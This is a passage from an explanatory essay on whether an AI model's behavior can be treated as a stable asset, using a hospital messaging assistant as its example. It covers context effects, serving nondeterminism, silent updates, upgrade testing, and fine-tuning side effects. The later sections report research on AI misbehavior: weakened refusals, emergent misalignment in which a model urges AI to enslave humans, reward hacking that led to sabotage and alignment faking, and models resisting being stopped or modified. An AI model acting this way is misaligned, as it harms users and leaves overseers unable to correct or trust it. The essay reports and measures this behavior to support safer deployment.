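Irrelevant software logs are an easy test of stability, whereas in real use the context usually tells the model what job it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices between two options in order to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth, neutral condition, the models got only the question. They could reason for up to 768 tokens before each choice, and the researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices in total.

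In one experiment, researchers asked models to compare 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were matters of fact (life expectancy and democracy). For each model and trait, the researchers compared the choices made in different contexts, two contexts at a time. Of the 300 comparisons, 37 percent showed a significant difference, while chance would produce about 5 percent at the threshold they used. The share was 40 percent for matters of taste and 31 percent for matters of fact.

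Two controls on the larger of the two Meta Llama models in the study tested whether any change to a prompt would have had the same effect. On that model, changing the writing task produced significant differences in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing the question and 5 percent for changing the temperature. Relative to their own averages, all five models shifted toward countries of the Global South when writing a video script and toward the Global North in the neutral condition.

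The other experiment repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and changes to an AI. The broad order was very stable, with an average rank correlation between contexts of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. World events such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease hardly moved.

Yet 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Both figures can be right because the outcomes range from catastrophes to miracles. Moving an outcome two or three places barely affects the correlation over all fifty, but it can reverse a choice between two similar outcomes. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the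 video script and for none in the other three contexts.

Exchange rates varied more across contexts. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The median, averaged over the models, was 2.47.

| Model | Country comparisons that differed, of 60 | Outcome ranks that differed | Average move in rank | Median shift in exchange rate |
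|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 12.0% | 2.7 places | 1.69 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 17.4% | 1.5 places | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 | 29.4% | 3.0 places | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 17.6% | 2.9 places | 2.49 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 33.0% | 2.6 places | 3.68 times |

Trhlik and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more sensitive to context, with Claude the most sensitive and the small Llama the least. The table only partly supports this. Claude's exchange rates shifted the most, but outcomes moved about as far for the small Llama as for Claude. Fewer of the small Llama's outcome shifts were statistically significant, as one would expect if its choices were noisier.

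Part of the 2.47-fold shift may be noise, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if context has no effect. The 2.47 is also a ratio of utilities, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many lives of one kind equal one of another, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4o's ten-to-one figure would change by a factor of 2.47.

A better defense of model-wide values is that a ghostwriter can make different choices in a newspaper column and a video script without having different values. The models may have been predicting what a student or a video blogger would want to write. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't distinguish this from a change in the model's preferences. The distinction matters a lot for whether models have values at all, but much less for the hospital, which has to deal with the drafts either way. The study also tested no medical writing, which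 is a bigger limitation for the hospital. Its results are a reason to test the assistant in its actual job, but they don't predict what those tests will show.

### Which values bend

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, studied which values depend most on context. They asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. They set each question against 625 backgrounds, which varied the economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. Then they converted the answers into scores for the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, tradition and benevolence.

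They describe the result with the formula v = C(P, E). The expressed value v depends on the prior P, which is what training has put into the weights, and on the environment E, which is the prompt. Cognition, C, is the reasoning that turns the two into an answer. This is close to p(y | w, s, c), but with reasoning separated from the settings as its own term. The measurements are more useful than the formula. Power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most with the background, while benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) hardly shifted. Reasoning made the models 10 to 14 percent less responsive to economic, normative and hierarchical pressure, but 13 percent more responsive to risk.

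That fits fairly well with what Trhlik and colleagues found. A model can favor human welfare in every context and still weigh particular lives against each other differently in a school essay than in a news article.

Zhang and colleagues also claim to know how hard each value is to change, but the evidence for this is weaker. For ten values in each of two small models, they predicted the smallest intervention that would shift the value, from a new prompt up to full retraining. On fresh data they were right in 14 of 20 cases. But a new prompt was enough in 17 of the 20, so guessing "prompt" every time would have been more accurate. For anyone hoping to list a model's values as fixed, the ease of shifting them is more worrying than the prediction errors.

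### The argument over personality

Zhang and colleagues took the idea for their formula from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who held that behavior depends on both the person and the environment. Psychologists later argued for years over how much each contributes. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies that had observed the same people in different situations, and found that the correlations were rarely much above 0.3. In one of the older studies, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child who cheated on a test in class was only slightly more likely than others to cheat at a game, so even if honesty was a trait, it did little to predict what a child would do next.

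Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists had been trying to predict single acts, when they should have been averaging over many. The arithmetic is on Epstein's side. If behavior in any two situations correlates at r, then the average over k situations correlates with the average over another k at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.3 and k at 20, the result is about 0.90. David Funder and Daniel Ozer added in 1983 that situations weren't such powerful predictors either. They converted the effects in some famous experiments on social pressure into correlations and got about 0.4.

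Mischel, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright watched children at a summer camp and recorded what set off their aggression. One child might lash out when an adult gave a warning but stay calm when another child teased, while a second child might do the reverse. The two could be equally aggressive overall, but each child's pattern tended to persist. Mischel and Shoda argued in 1995 that these if-then patterns were part of personality, and that averaging behavior across situations had removed them from the data.

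The hospital can use both replies, for different purposes. An average over thousands of messages is good enough to estimate how many drafts the nurses will have to correct next month, as long as the mix of messages stays the same. It is little help in predicting the draft for a parent who writes at midnight. For that, the hospital needs the if-then version, which is how often a draft gives dose advice if the message asks about a child's medication. The separate rates for routine and unusual requests give the same information.

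The comparison with people has limits. Mischel's correlations measured whether the more honest child in one situation was also the more honest in another, while the hospital has one assistant and wants to know its actual failure rate. The hospital can also run a test that psychologists never could with people, by giving the assistant the same message a thousand times from the same starting point, then changing one sentence and repeating the test.

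### What the hospital can list

The second premise is false in general, but a weaker version holds. A hospital can list a model's disposition as an asset if it also lists the contexts where someone measured it. How much more the entry needs to include depends on the disposition.

| Disposition | Where it belongs | What has to go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks saving a life above receiving money | The model | Version, and the tasks in which somebody tested it |
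| Gives dose advice in 1 percent of routine drafts and 20 percent of unusual ones | The assistant | System prompt, settings, a definition of each kind of message, and the current mix |
| Favors one group of patients over another when their needs conflict | The assistant in one particular task | The exact wording of the task, and the range of results when staff vary it |
| Never sends a reply that a nurse hasn't approved | The access controls | Proof that the assistant can't send messages |

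The hospital will use the entry on dose advice most. Staff can keep it current by sorting a sample of each month's messages and recalculating the average. They should measure again if a new kind of message appears, as they would after editing the system prompt. A test is also a context, and a model may be able to recognize it.

The entry on groups of patients needs the most caution. Suppose the digital team decides that an assistant that drafts good replies could also sort the inbox and choose which patients a nurse should see first. The model, its version and the patients would stay the same. But sorting means weighing one patient's need against another's, and the models that Trhlik and colleagues tested were inconsistent across tasks in that sort of choice. The hospital would have to treat the sorting assistant as untested, however well the drafting had gone.

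## How behavior changes while the model's name stays the same

The third premise of the asset view is that behavior persists until its owner changes it. Suppose the hospital approved its assistant in March, and nobody there has changed the system prompt or the settings since. In September the register still shows the same dated model name, but the nurses complain that the drafts have become curt and that the assistant now declines to discuss some medicines.

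There are four possible causes. The provider may have replaced the model's weights and kept the name. It may have kept the weights but changed the software around them, including the rules for how long the model reasons before it answers. The nurses may have seen an unlucky run of answers, since the software picks each token at random. Or the provider's computers may have rounded their arithmetic differently because they were handling more requests at once. Luck and rounding affected the answers in March too, so the hospital has to know how much variation they cause before it can recognize drift.

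| Cause | What differs in p(y \| w, s, c) | Does a pinned version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | w | Yes, if the provider keeps its word |
| New serving software or reasoning policy | s, and sometimes c | No |
| Random sampling | Only y, the draft that happens to come out | No, though a low temperature reduces it |
| Rounding | A part of s that varies from one request to the next | No, though special software removes it |

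### Variation when nothing has changed

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent two small models the same prompts 20 or 30 times each. At temperature 0.7, the number of distinct answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was 99 percent of the number of runs. The paper misdates the release of the other model, Meta's Llama 3.1, by most of a year, so its figures are best taken as rough. It also counts every paraphrase as a new answer. A nurse wouldn't care whether a draft opens with "Thanks for your message" or "Thank you for writing", and the difference isn't evidence that the model has changed.

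The same message often produces different drafts even with the temperature set to 0, although the software then always picks the most likely token and the draft should not change. Nicholson found that, at this setting, the number of distinct answers was still 24 percent of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Llama.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. Adding 1,230 and 4 first gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but the same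 thing happens. When Thinking Machines added one set of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large grids of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and the results matched to the last bit. Many engineers had blamed parallel processing, because a graphics chip does thousands of additions at once and their order might depend on which part of the chip finishes first. The software that runs a language model normally adds in a fixed order for a given workload, but from the hospital's side the workload keeps changing.

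For efficiency, a provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. In a large batch, each core of the chip can take one request and compute a long sum by itself. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the subtotals. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. The same hospital message can therefore get slightly different probabilities at noon and at three in the morning, even though no content from other customers' messages enters the calculation.

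A tiny rounding difference can change a model's answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. If rounding puts the other token ahead, the software picks it, and the rest of the answer builds on it. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but a switch between "call us today" and "call us if it gets worse" would matter more to a patient.

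The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. This is most work in attention, the step where the model weighs the earlier tokens. To process 1,000 earlier tokens, the usual software might split them into four groups of 250 to keep four cores busy, but might use a different number of groups at another time. The revised software always uses groups of 256, with the remaining 232 tokens in a last group, so the grouping doesn't depend on the load. After similar changes to two other steps, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

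The fix slows the model down. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the better of two versions of the fix. Thinking Machines hadn't optimized it much, so the slowdown may shrink. A hospital that runs its own model might accept slower replies to get drafts it can reproduce exactly, but it can't install the fix on a provider's computers.

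### New weights under an old name

Some model names are designed to refer to different versions over time. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for Claude customers, explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated version of that model, so a customer who wants a fixed version has to include the date. From the next generation on, names have no dates, and "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself the fixed version. Two entries in a register could therefore look alike even though only one refers to a fixed version.

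The best-known early evidence that a model can change while keeping its name comes from Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that the share of generated code that would run directly fell from 52 percent to 10 percent between the two versions. Much of the fall was due to formatting. The June version put marks around its code that display it neatly in a chat window, but a program that tried to run the whole reply would fail on them. The code itself may have been no worse, but software that expected only code would still fail. OpenAI has continued to update models in its chat product under one name, including the 2025 version of GPT-4o that it withdrew for flattering users.

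Pinned versions are meant to keep a model's behavior from changing, but Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports that one of them changed. In Liu's experiment, an agent chose among 11 ways of prompting a model, GPT-4o judged the resulting answers, and the agent came to favor the prompting methods that won. Liu measured how much practice on one kind of task altered what the agent then learned on another, where 0 means no effect and anything above about 0.5 is substantial. Eight runs with a dated version of GPT-4o averaged 1.18 in May 2026, but eight runs with the same dated name all gave exactly 0 in June. Liu concludes that the only plausible explanation is a silent update, in which the provider changes a model without announcing it or changing the name.

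A simpler explanation is a fault somewhere between Liu and the model. Liu reached GPT-4o through a proxy, an intermediary that passes requests on, so it isn't certain which model answered or whether its verdicts arrived intact. Exact zeros are also odd in a procedure that involves random draws. When Liu repeated the experiment through a different service on June 27, the effect returned to nearly full strength, at 0.99. OpenAI could have changed the model and changed it back within weeks, but a fault at the proxy would produce the same pattern. The case is still a useful warning for a hospital that buys its model through a reseller, because the reseller is one more company that can change which model is supplied under the same name.

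### The same weights, served differently

Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. The promise doesn't cover the serving infrastructure, which includes the router that sends each request to a server, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, and the logic that samples tokens. Updates to these occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". The company advises customers who notice a difference in a previously stable model to suspect such an update first. Pinning a version therefore fixes w but only part of s.

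Anthropic was more confident in April 2024, when its employee Jason Clinton replied to complaints about Claude by saying that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and that nobody had changed the sampling temperature. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," Clinton wrote in the comment, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) republished.

In August and early September 2025, Claude's users again complained of worse answers, and Anthropic found three separate bugs. All three were in the infrastructure around the model, according to InfoQ (2025), a site for software developers. Checking a hash of the approved weights file would therefore not have revealed them. The technology news site The Decoder reported that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the software selected lower-quality responses too often.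 Chishti and colleagues put the routing errors at up to 16 percent of requests. The causes were hard to find because the symptoms differed between models and hardware platforms, and Anthropic's internal checks did not detect them until users had reported the problem many times. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on September 17.

The company behind a finished product can change even more, because it also writes part of the context. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming assistant in spring 2026, while the names of the underlying models stayed the same. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning made the program look frozen. On March 26, it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but a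 bug cleared it again on every turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20. None of them affected customers who sent requests directly to the models.

That hidden context can be large. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, intercepted what such programs send and found that Anthropic's command-line tool by default added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools to each question. A hospital that builds its own assistant controls this context but can still change it by accident. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, note that an overloaded system may cut the context short, retrieve fewer documents or switch off a checking step. On a busy day, the hospital's assistant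 might draft replies without the patient's recent notes in its context.

Huang also has the strongest evidence of drift under a pinned version. The study put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models in 1.35 million trials, varying the wording and the order of the options. Huang compared matched trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from June and August 2026, sent through the same client with the same fixed text around each question, apart from date and version stamps. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before 59 percent of its answers in June and before none in August. Huang could bring the reasoning back only by changing the configuration, but the model then reasoned before every answer, so the change did not restore its June behavior.

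Even with reasoning off, the order of the options had roughly half as much effect as before, and the model began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care. But a measure of bias between "yes" and "no" stayed the same to three decimal places, so a hospital that tracked only that measure would have concluded that nothing had changed. The estimate of the halving is imprecise because the main comparison rests on 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons gave a similar figure. Huang found no notice from Anthropic about the changes and couldn't identify which part of the serving software was responsible.

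Some results from the same study support the asset view. Huang sent identical prompts to three other models again after some days or weeks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5 percent of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8 percent of the time after two. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 85.6 percent of the time after three to fourteen days. Most of that difference looks like random sampling, because Luna's answers also varied a lot between ordinary repeats, and its average position on the dilemmas moved by just 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. So behavior can persist for weeks under one name, and perhaps it usually does, but the hospital can't tell from the name alone whether the behavior has changed.

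### How much two versions disagree

Comparing average scores is a poor way to find out whether behavior has changed. A better measure is the disagreement rate, the share of requests on which two versions give different results. Somebody first has to decide what counts as a different result, such as whether a draft is right or wrong, or whether it contains dose advice. Then

D = Σ q(c) × P(a ≠ b | c)

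where q(c) is again the share of traffic from context c, and a and b are the two versions' results in that context.

Suppose the old and new versions of the assistant each get 90 percent of replies right, or 100 wrong out of 1,000. If both fail on the same 100 messages, there are no messages that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If their errors don't overlap, there are 200 such messages, or 20 percent. If their errors are independent, there are about 180, or 18 percent (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). A chart of the assistant's accuracy would show a flat line at 90 percent in all three cases.

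An update hurts users when the new version gets wrong what the old one got right. Researchers call these cases negative flips, and they can occur even when the new version is better overall. If accuracy on 1,000 cases rises from 90 to 93 percent, the new version might fix all 100 of the old errors and make 70 new ones, so the two versions would disagree on 17 percent of cases. The nurses would probably notice the new errors more than the improvement. After six months with the old assistant, they know which drafts to read closely and which to skim, and the new errors could all be in the drafts they skim.

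Random sampling complicates the measurement, because the same version can produce different drafts for the same message. If every message has a 10 percent chance of getting a wrong draft, two drafts from the same version will differ in correctness 18 percent of the time. An 18 percent disagreement rate between March and September would then be no evidence of change. The hospital should run each test message twice on the day of approval and record how often the two results differ. A later disagreement rate suggests drift only if it is clearly higher than that baseline.

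### Servers drift too

A server's behavior can also change unless someone maintains it. An engineer changes a setting by hand to end an outage and forgets to write it down, or one machine in ten misses a security update. After a year, ten servers that began as identical copies may all behave slightly differently. IT departments call this configuration drift, and they still manage servers as assets. A defender of the asset view could fairly ask why models should have to meet a higher standard.

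The usual fix is to declare the configuration, which means writing the server's baseline in a file that a tool can read. The tool compares each server with the file and corrects whatever differs. Many teams go further and never repair servers. They delete a faulty one and have the tool build a replacement from the file, so nobody needs to find out what went wrong.

This works for a model that the hospital runs itself. The hospital can save the weights, the serving software, the settings, the system prompt and the index of documents. If the drafts look strange in September, it can rebuild the March assistant and run the same messages through it and the current one. With the fix from Thinking Machines and the temperature at 0, it could expect the rebuilt assistant's drafts to match the March originals word for word. The hospital would also have to record the graphics chip and the versions of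 the mathematical software, because the same calculation can give a slightly different answer on others. At a higher temperature, the rebuilt assistant would choose words with the same probabilities but write different drafts, so the hospital would have to compare rates across many drafts.

For a rented model, the hospital can declare only the model's name, the prompt and a few settings. It could reproduce all of these exactly and still get September's behavior. Switching to the previous dated name, the "way back" in the hospital's register, is only a partial rollback, because the earlier weights now run on the provider's current serving software. The hospital can also switch back only until the provider retires that version, and Anthropic gives every model name its own retirement schedule.

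Hospitals also rent databases, and they can't rebuild the parts that belong to the cloud company. Chishti and colleagues argue that such services typically come with versions and service agreements, whereas the provider of a language model doesn't define how it should behave in terms that a customer could test. If an update makes a rented database return the wrong appointment, the hospital and the vendor will agree that something is broken. But if an update makes a language model's drafts curt, the provider may consider this an improvement, and its contract probably allows the change. So the comparison with servers is sound when the hospital holds all the parts, but a hospital that rents the model often can't undo drift, even though it can detect it.

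### Testing before an upgrade

To detect such changes, Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers write a contract that sets measurable limits on the model's behavior, and build a set of tests for each kind of risk. An upgrade gate then blocks any new version that breaks even one limit until somebody has reviewed it. In their example, a company uses a model to write code. At least 95 percent of the database code must pass the tests, all structured data must be in the right format, and no code may break a security rule.

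The hospital's gate could apply limits like these to its fixed set of sample messages:

| Kind of message | Limit for a new version |
|---|---|
| Questions about medication | Dose advice in no more than 2 percent of drafts |
| Possible emergencies | Every draft tells the patient to seek help at once |
| Appointments | The right date and place in at least 98 percent of drafts |
| Messages in other languages | The same limits, tested separately |

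Abbas and colleagues argue for keeping some of these limits absolute. A hospital can put a price on a nurse's wasted time and weigh it against the cost of a better model, but a severe clinical error has no agreed price, so they would cap its probability instead. Under that rule, a new version that handles appointments very well but misses more emergencies fails.

The evidence that such gates work is still thin. Chishti and colleagues tried 25 prompts on seven Claude models, with three to five runs of each. Login and database code stayed fairly stable across models, but tasks with structured output often went wrong. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. A database function from Sonnet 4 also passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The researchers suspected a silent change in the infrastructure, but with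 so few runs, chance explains the failure just as well.

They chose their thresholds by intuition and acknowledge that there is no settled way to set them. The number of test messages matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the current version gives dose advice in 2 percent of medication drafts, and the hospital tests a new version on 200 messages. If the new version is equally good, the hospital should expect 4 bad drafts. If it blocks the upgrade at 8 or more, it will wrongly block an equally good version about 5 percent of the time, which is tolerable. But a version that gives dose advice twice as often will still have about a 45 percent chance of being approved. With 1,000 messages and a cutoff of 28, the chance of blocking an equally good version stays at about 5 percent, and the chance of approving the worse one falls to about 2 percent.

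When the provider announces a new version and keeps the old one available, the hospital can test the new version before switching. If the provider changes the model without notice, the hospital would have to run the tests on a schedule, perhaps every night, and some drafts from the changed model would reach the nurses before the tests detected the change. The hospital could then adjust the prompt, have nurses check certain drafts more carefully, switch to another provider's model that has already passed the same tests, or have nurses go back to writing replies themselves.

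Providers have trouble with this too, even with full access to their own systems. Anthropic tested the instruction to keep responses short for several weeks and saw no loss of quality. It ran a broader set of tests only after users complained, and one of those tests showed a 3 percent drop. The company has since promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to that system prompt, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

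The hospital can copy the gradual release while both the old and new versions are available. For a week, it could generate a draft from each version for every message, show nurses only the old version's draft, and use software to flag pairs in which only one draft contains dose advice. If the software flags 3 percent of 1,000 messages, a clinician has 30 pairs to read before the hospital decides whether to switch.

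## How fine-tuning changes behavior it was not aimed at

A hospital can also change a model on purpose. If nurses want shorter drafts, for example, the digital team can collect 1,000 of the nurses' best short replies and pay the provider to fine-tune the model on them. The fourth premise of the asset view is that such a change affects only the behavior it targets, in this case the length of the drafts.

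Changes to the records database mostly affect only what the engineer meant to change. If an engineer rewords a label on the appointments screen, the prescriptions stay the same, because the system stores them somewhere else. When engineers do break something by accident, they can usually trace the fault along a documented connection.

### One set of weights for every task

A language model uses the same weights for all its behavior, from drafting a note about parking to answering a question about insulin. Fine-tuning on the short replies therefore changes the weights behind every draft, including drafts on subjects not in the examples. LoRA, a popular method that needs less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, but the model uses the added weights for every message too.

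Side effects are possible, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) rejects a decent argument that they should be tiny. A model's safety behavior seems to depend on a small part of its weights. Earlier researchers found that deleting a particular 3 percent of the weights wrecked it. Suppose a model has n weights, and its safety behavior is sensitive to changes in only d independent directions, each a particular combination of adjustments. A random change to the weights then puts only about d/n of its squared length into those directions. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions (made-up numbers), that is one part in 8 million. By this argument, training on short replies should barely affect safety behavior.

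Unlike a random change, training takes many small steps, each computed from where the last one ended. Springer and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this path bends toward the sensitive directions, even if it starts out pointing away from them. Early in training, movement in those directions grows at least with the square of training time, and damage grows with the square of the movement. Damage therefore grows at least with the fourth power of training time, so twice as much training could do 16 times as much harm. The main version of the proof assumes a model that starts out perfect at each safety skill, which no real model is. The proof explains how harmless training could weaken a model's safeguards, but a hospital couldn't use it to predict the effect of training on its own 1,000 replies.

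### Weaker refusals after harmless training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After one pass through the Alpaca collection, the share of replies scoring 5 rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Meta's Llama 2. The Dolly collection had a somewhat smaller effect.

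After fine-tuning, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helped only partly. Adding 250 examples lowered GPT-3.5's compliance rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 22.1 percent.

Those models are several generations old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on just 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose to 85.7 percent, while accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10 percent. An owner who tested only the model's knowledge would have seen the modest drop in accuracy and missed the safety failure.

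Guo and colleagues compared the effects of fine-tuning on harmless examples that conflicted most with safety, examples that conflicted least, and examples chosen at random. All three did comparable damage to the model's safety training. This is evidence against one popular explanation, that a few conflicting examples in a harmless dataset cause the damage. If that were so, a hospital could prevent the damage by finding those examples and removing them.

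The researchers trace the failure to the last layers of the model, where it turns its internal calculations into words. The model still computes a signal in favor of refusing, but a signal in favor of complying now outweighs it. This fits with how easily the damage can be reversed. Training on a few examples of refusals restored the behavior, and starting each reply with the opening words of a refusal could halve the success rate of harmful requests without any training.

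### Broad misconduct from a narrow lesson

A model that refuses less still mostly does what its user asks. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger effect. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The model learned to do the same, writing insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

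The fine-tuned GPT-4o also changed in conversations unrelated to code. On eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave harmful or hostile answers 20 percent of the time. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that follows training on a narrow kind of bad example. The rate of harmful answers was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

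Control runs helped narrow down the cause. The same training with secure code had no such effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming hostile in general. The insecure-code models, by contrast, mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests but were harmful in ways nobody had asked for, so a hospital that tested only for refusals could approve one of them.

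Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. A malicious assistant would write code with a hidden flaw, and a model can fit such examples by becoming more like that assistant everywhere. Wang and colleagues (2025) found some support for this inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They identified internal features that correspond to kinds of character, and a "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly. They also produced the effect by training on wrong advice in several fields. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonish ones, and a reviewer is more likely to miss the subtle ones.

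A model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one domain can learn to misbehave only in that domain. But according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, general misalignment is measurably more stable and more efficient, so training tends to produce it instead. The paper also reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this effect, called emergent misalignment. Treating behavior as a controllable asset relies on reviewers who can judge what a proposed change will affect, which the surveyed experts could not do in this case.

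Developers may get better at predicting how fine-tuning will change behavior it was not aimed at. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that these unintended changes varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

This can happen without anyone supplying bad examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that learned to cheat during training on real programming tasks, collecting the reward without doing the work. According to Kaplan's summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the model became misaligned on six evaluations, including ones for sabotage and for pretending to be aligned. After further safety training on chat questions, the misconduct no longer showed up in chat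 evaluations, but it persisted when the model worked as an agent, taking actions with tools. For the hospital, a clean set of drafts would be weak evidence of how the assistant would behave once it had learned to book appointments by itself.

### Measuring the change at known doses

Studies like these usually report a rate before and after training, but seldom how far the rate would have moved by chance. Kaplan, who teaches computer science at Stanford, treats this as a calibration problem. A laboratory trusts a scale after weighing the same object twice and then weighing an object of known weight.

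Kaplan fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't. The training set always had the same 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one available, and Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers from 0 to 100 percent. Kaplan compared every result with the model trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

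Kaplan then asked questions unrelated to medicine. Thirty were about self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down chances to gain more resources, access or influence than its task needs, and thirty were about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these sixty questions came in six wordings. Kaplan also included 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A larger model classified the answers as aligned or not aligned. On a sample of clear answers, it agreed with two reviewers, one of them an AI, 96 percent of the time.

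In the null test, each version of a model answered every question twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 versions, the two rounds of self-interest answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference looked statistically significant for 2 of the 40, about what chance would produce at the usual 5 percent level.

From the noise, Kaplan worked out the smallest drift the test could reliably find:

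minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of a chance difference. Researchers count a measured drift as real at the 5 percent level only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true drift were exactly that size, they would detect it only half the time, because noise would push the measurement below the threshold as often as above it. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true drift must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

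With reasoning on, the smallest drift the test could detect in Qwen was about 3 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, detecting a drift half as large would take 120 questions instead of 30. With reasoning off, the model's answers varied more, and the minimum rose to roughly 6.5 to 8 points. For the harmful requests it was between 11 and 23 points, so that part of the test could detect only large changes. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' own answers, so a better judge would hardly have helped.

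The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's share of aligned answers on self-interest. It also shows how often Qwen gave harmful answers to medical questions kept out of its training data.

| Harmful share of training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Harmful medical answers, Qwen reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, Qwen reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
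| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
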